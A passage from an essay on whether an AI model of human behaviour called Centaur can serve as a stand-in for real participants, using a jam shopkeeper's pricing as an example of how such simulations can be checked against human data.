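These are good objections to treating Centaur as an explanation of the mind, but a stand-in doesn't have to explain anything. Namazova and colleagues point out that the program AlphaFold is very useful for predicting the shapes of proteins, even though it doesn't model how they fold. A stand-in could be useful in the same way if it predicts behaviour in the situations where people want to use it.

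A shopkeeper ordering next month's jam only needs simulated customers to buy the right number of jars at this month's prices. Matching choices can also be enough for trying out an experiment before recruiting people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using simulated behaviour this way, with regular checks against human data the simulator hasn't seen. A mistake does relatively little harm if people still take part in the final experiment. But if each participant makes a series of choices, predicting single choices accurately isn't enough, because the simulator has to produce a realistic series by itself.

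Simulated customers may make the same choices as real ones at current prices but weigh price differently, so a match at those prices is not enough for a shopkeeper who plans to raise them. A match is also not enough for the sunscreen company if it wants to know which objection to address. Using a model's choices as evidence for a theory of human thought requires even more, because the model may make the same choices as people for reasons the theory doesn't describe.

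The shopkeeper can check her simulation without knowing how the model works. She could offer a small group of people the same jams at several prices, give the model the same choices, and compare how much each price change affects sales. If the effects are similar, she has some reason to trust the simulation at prices in between. She would have less reason to trust it at a much higher price, or for a product her customers buy for different reasons.
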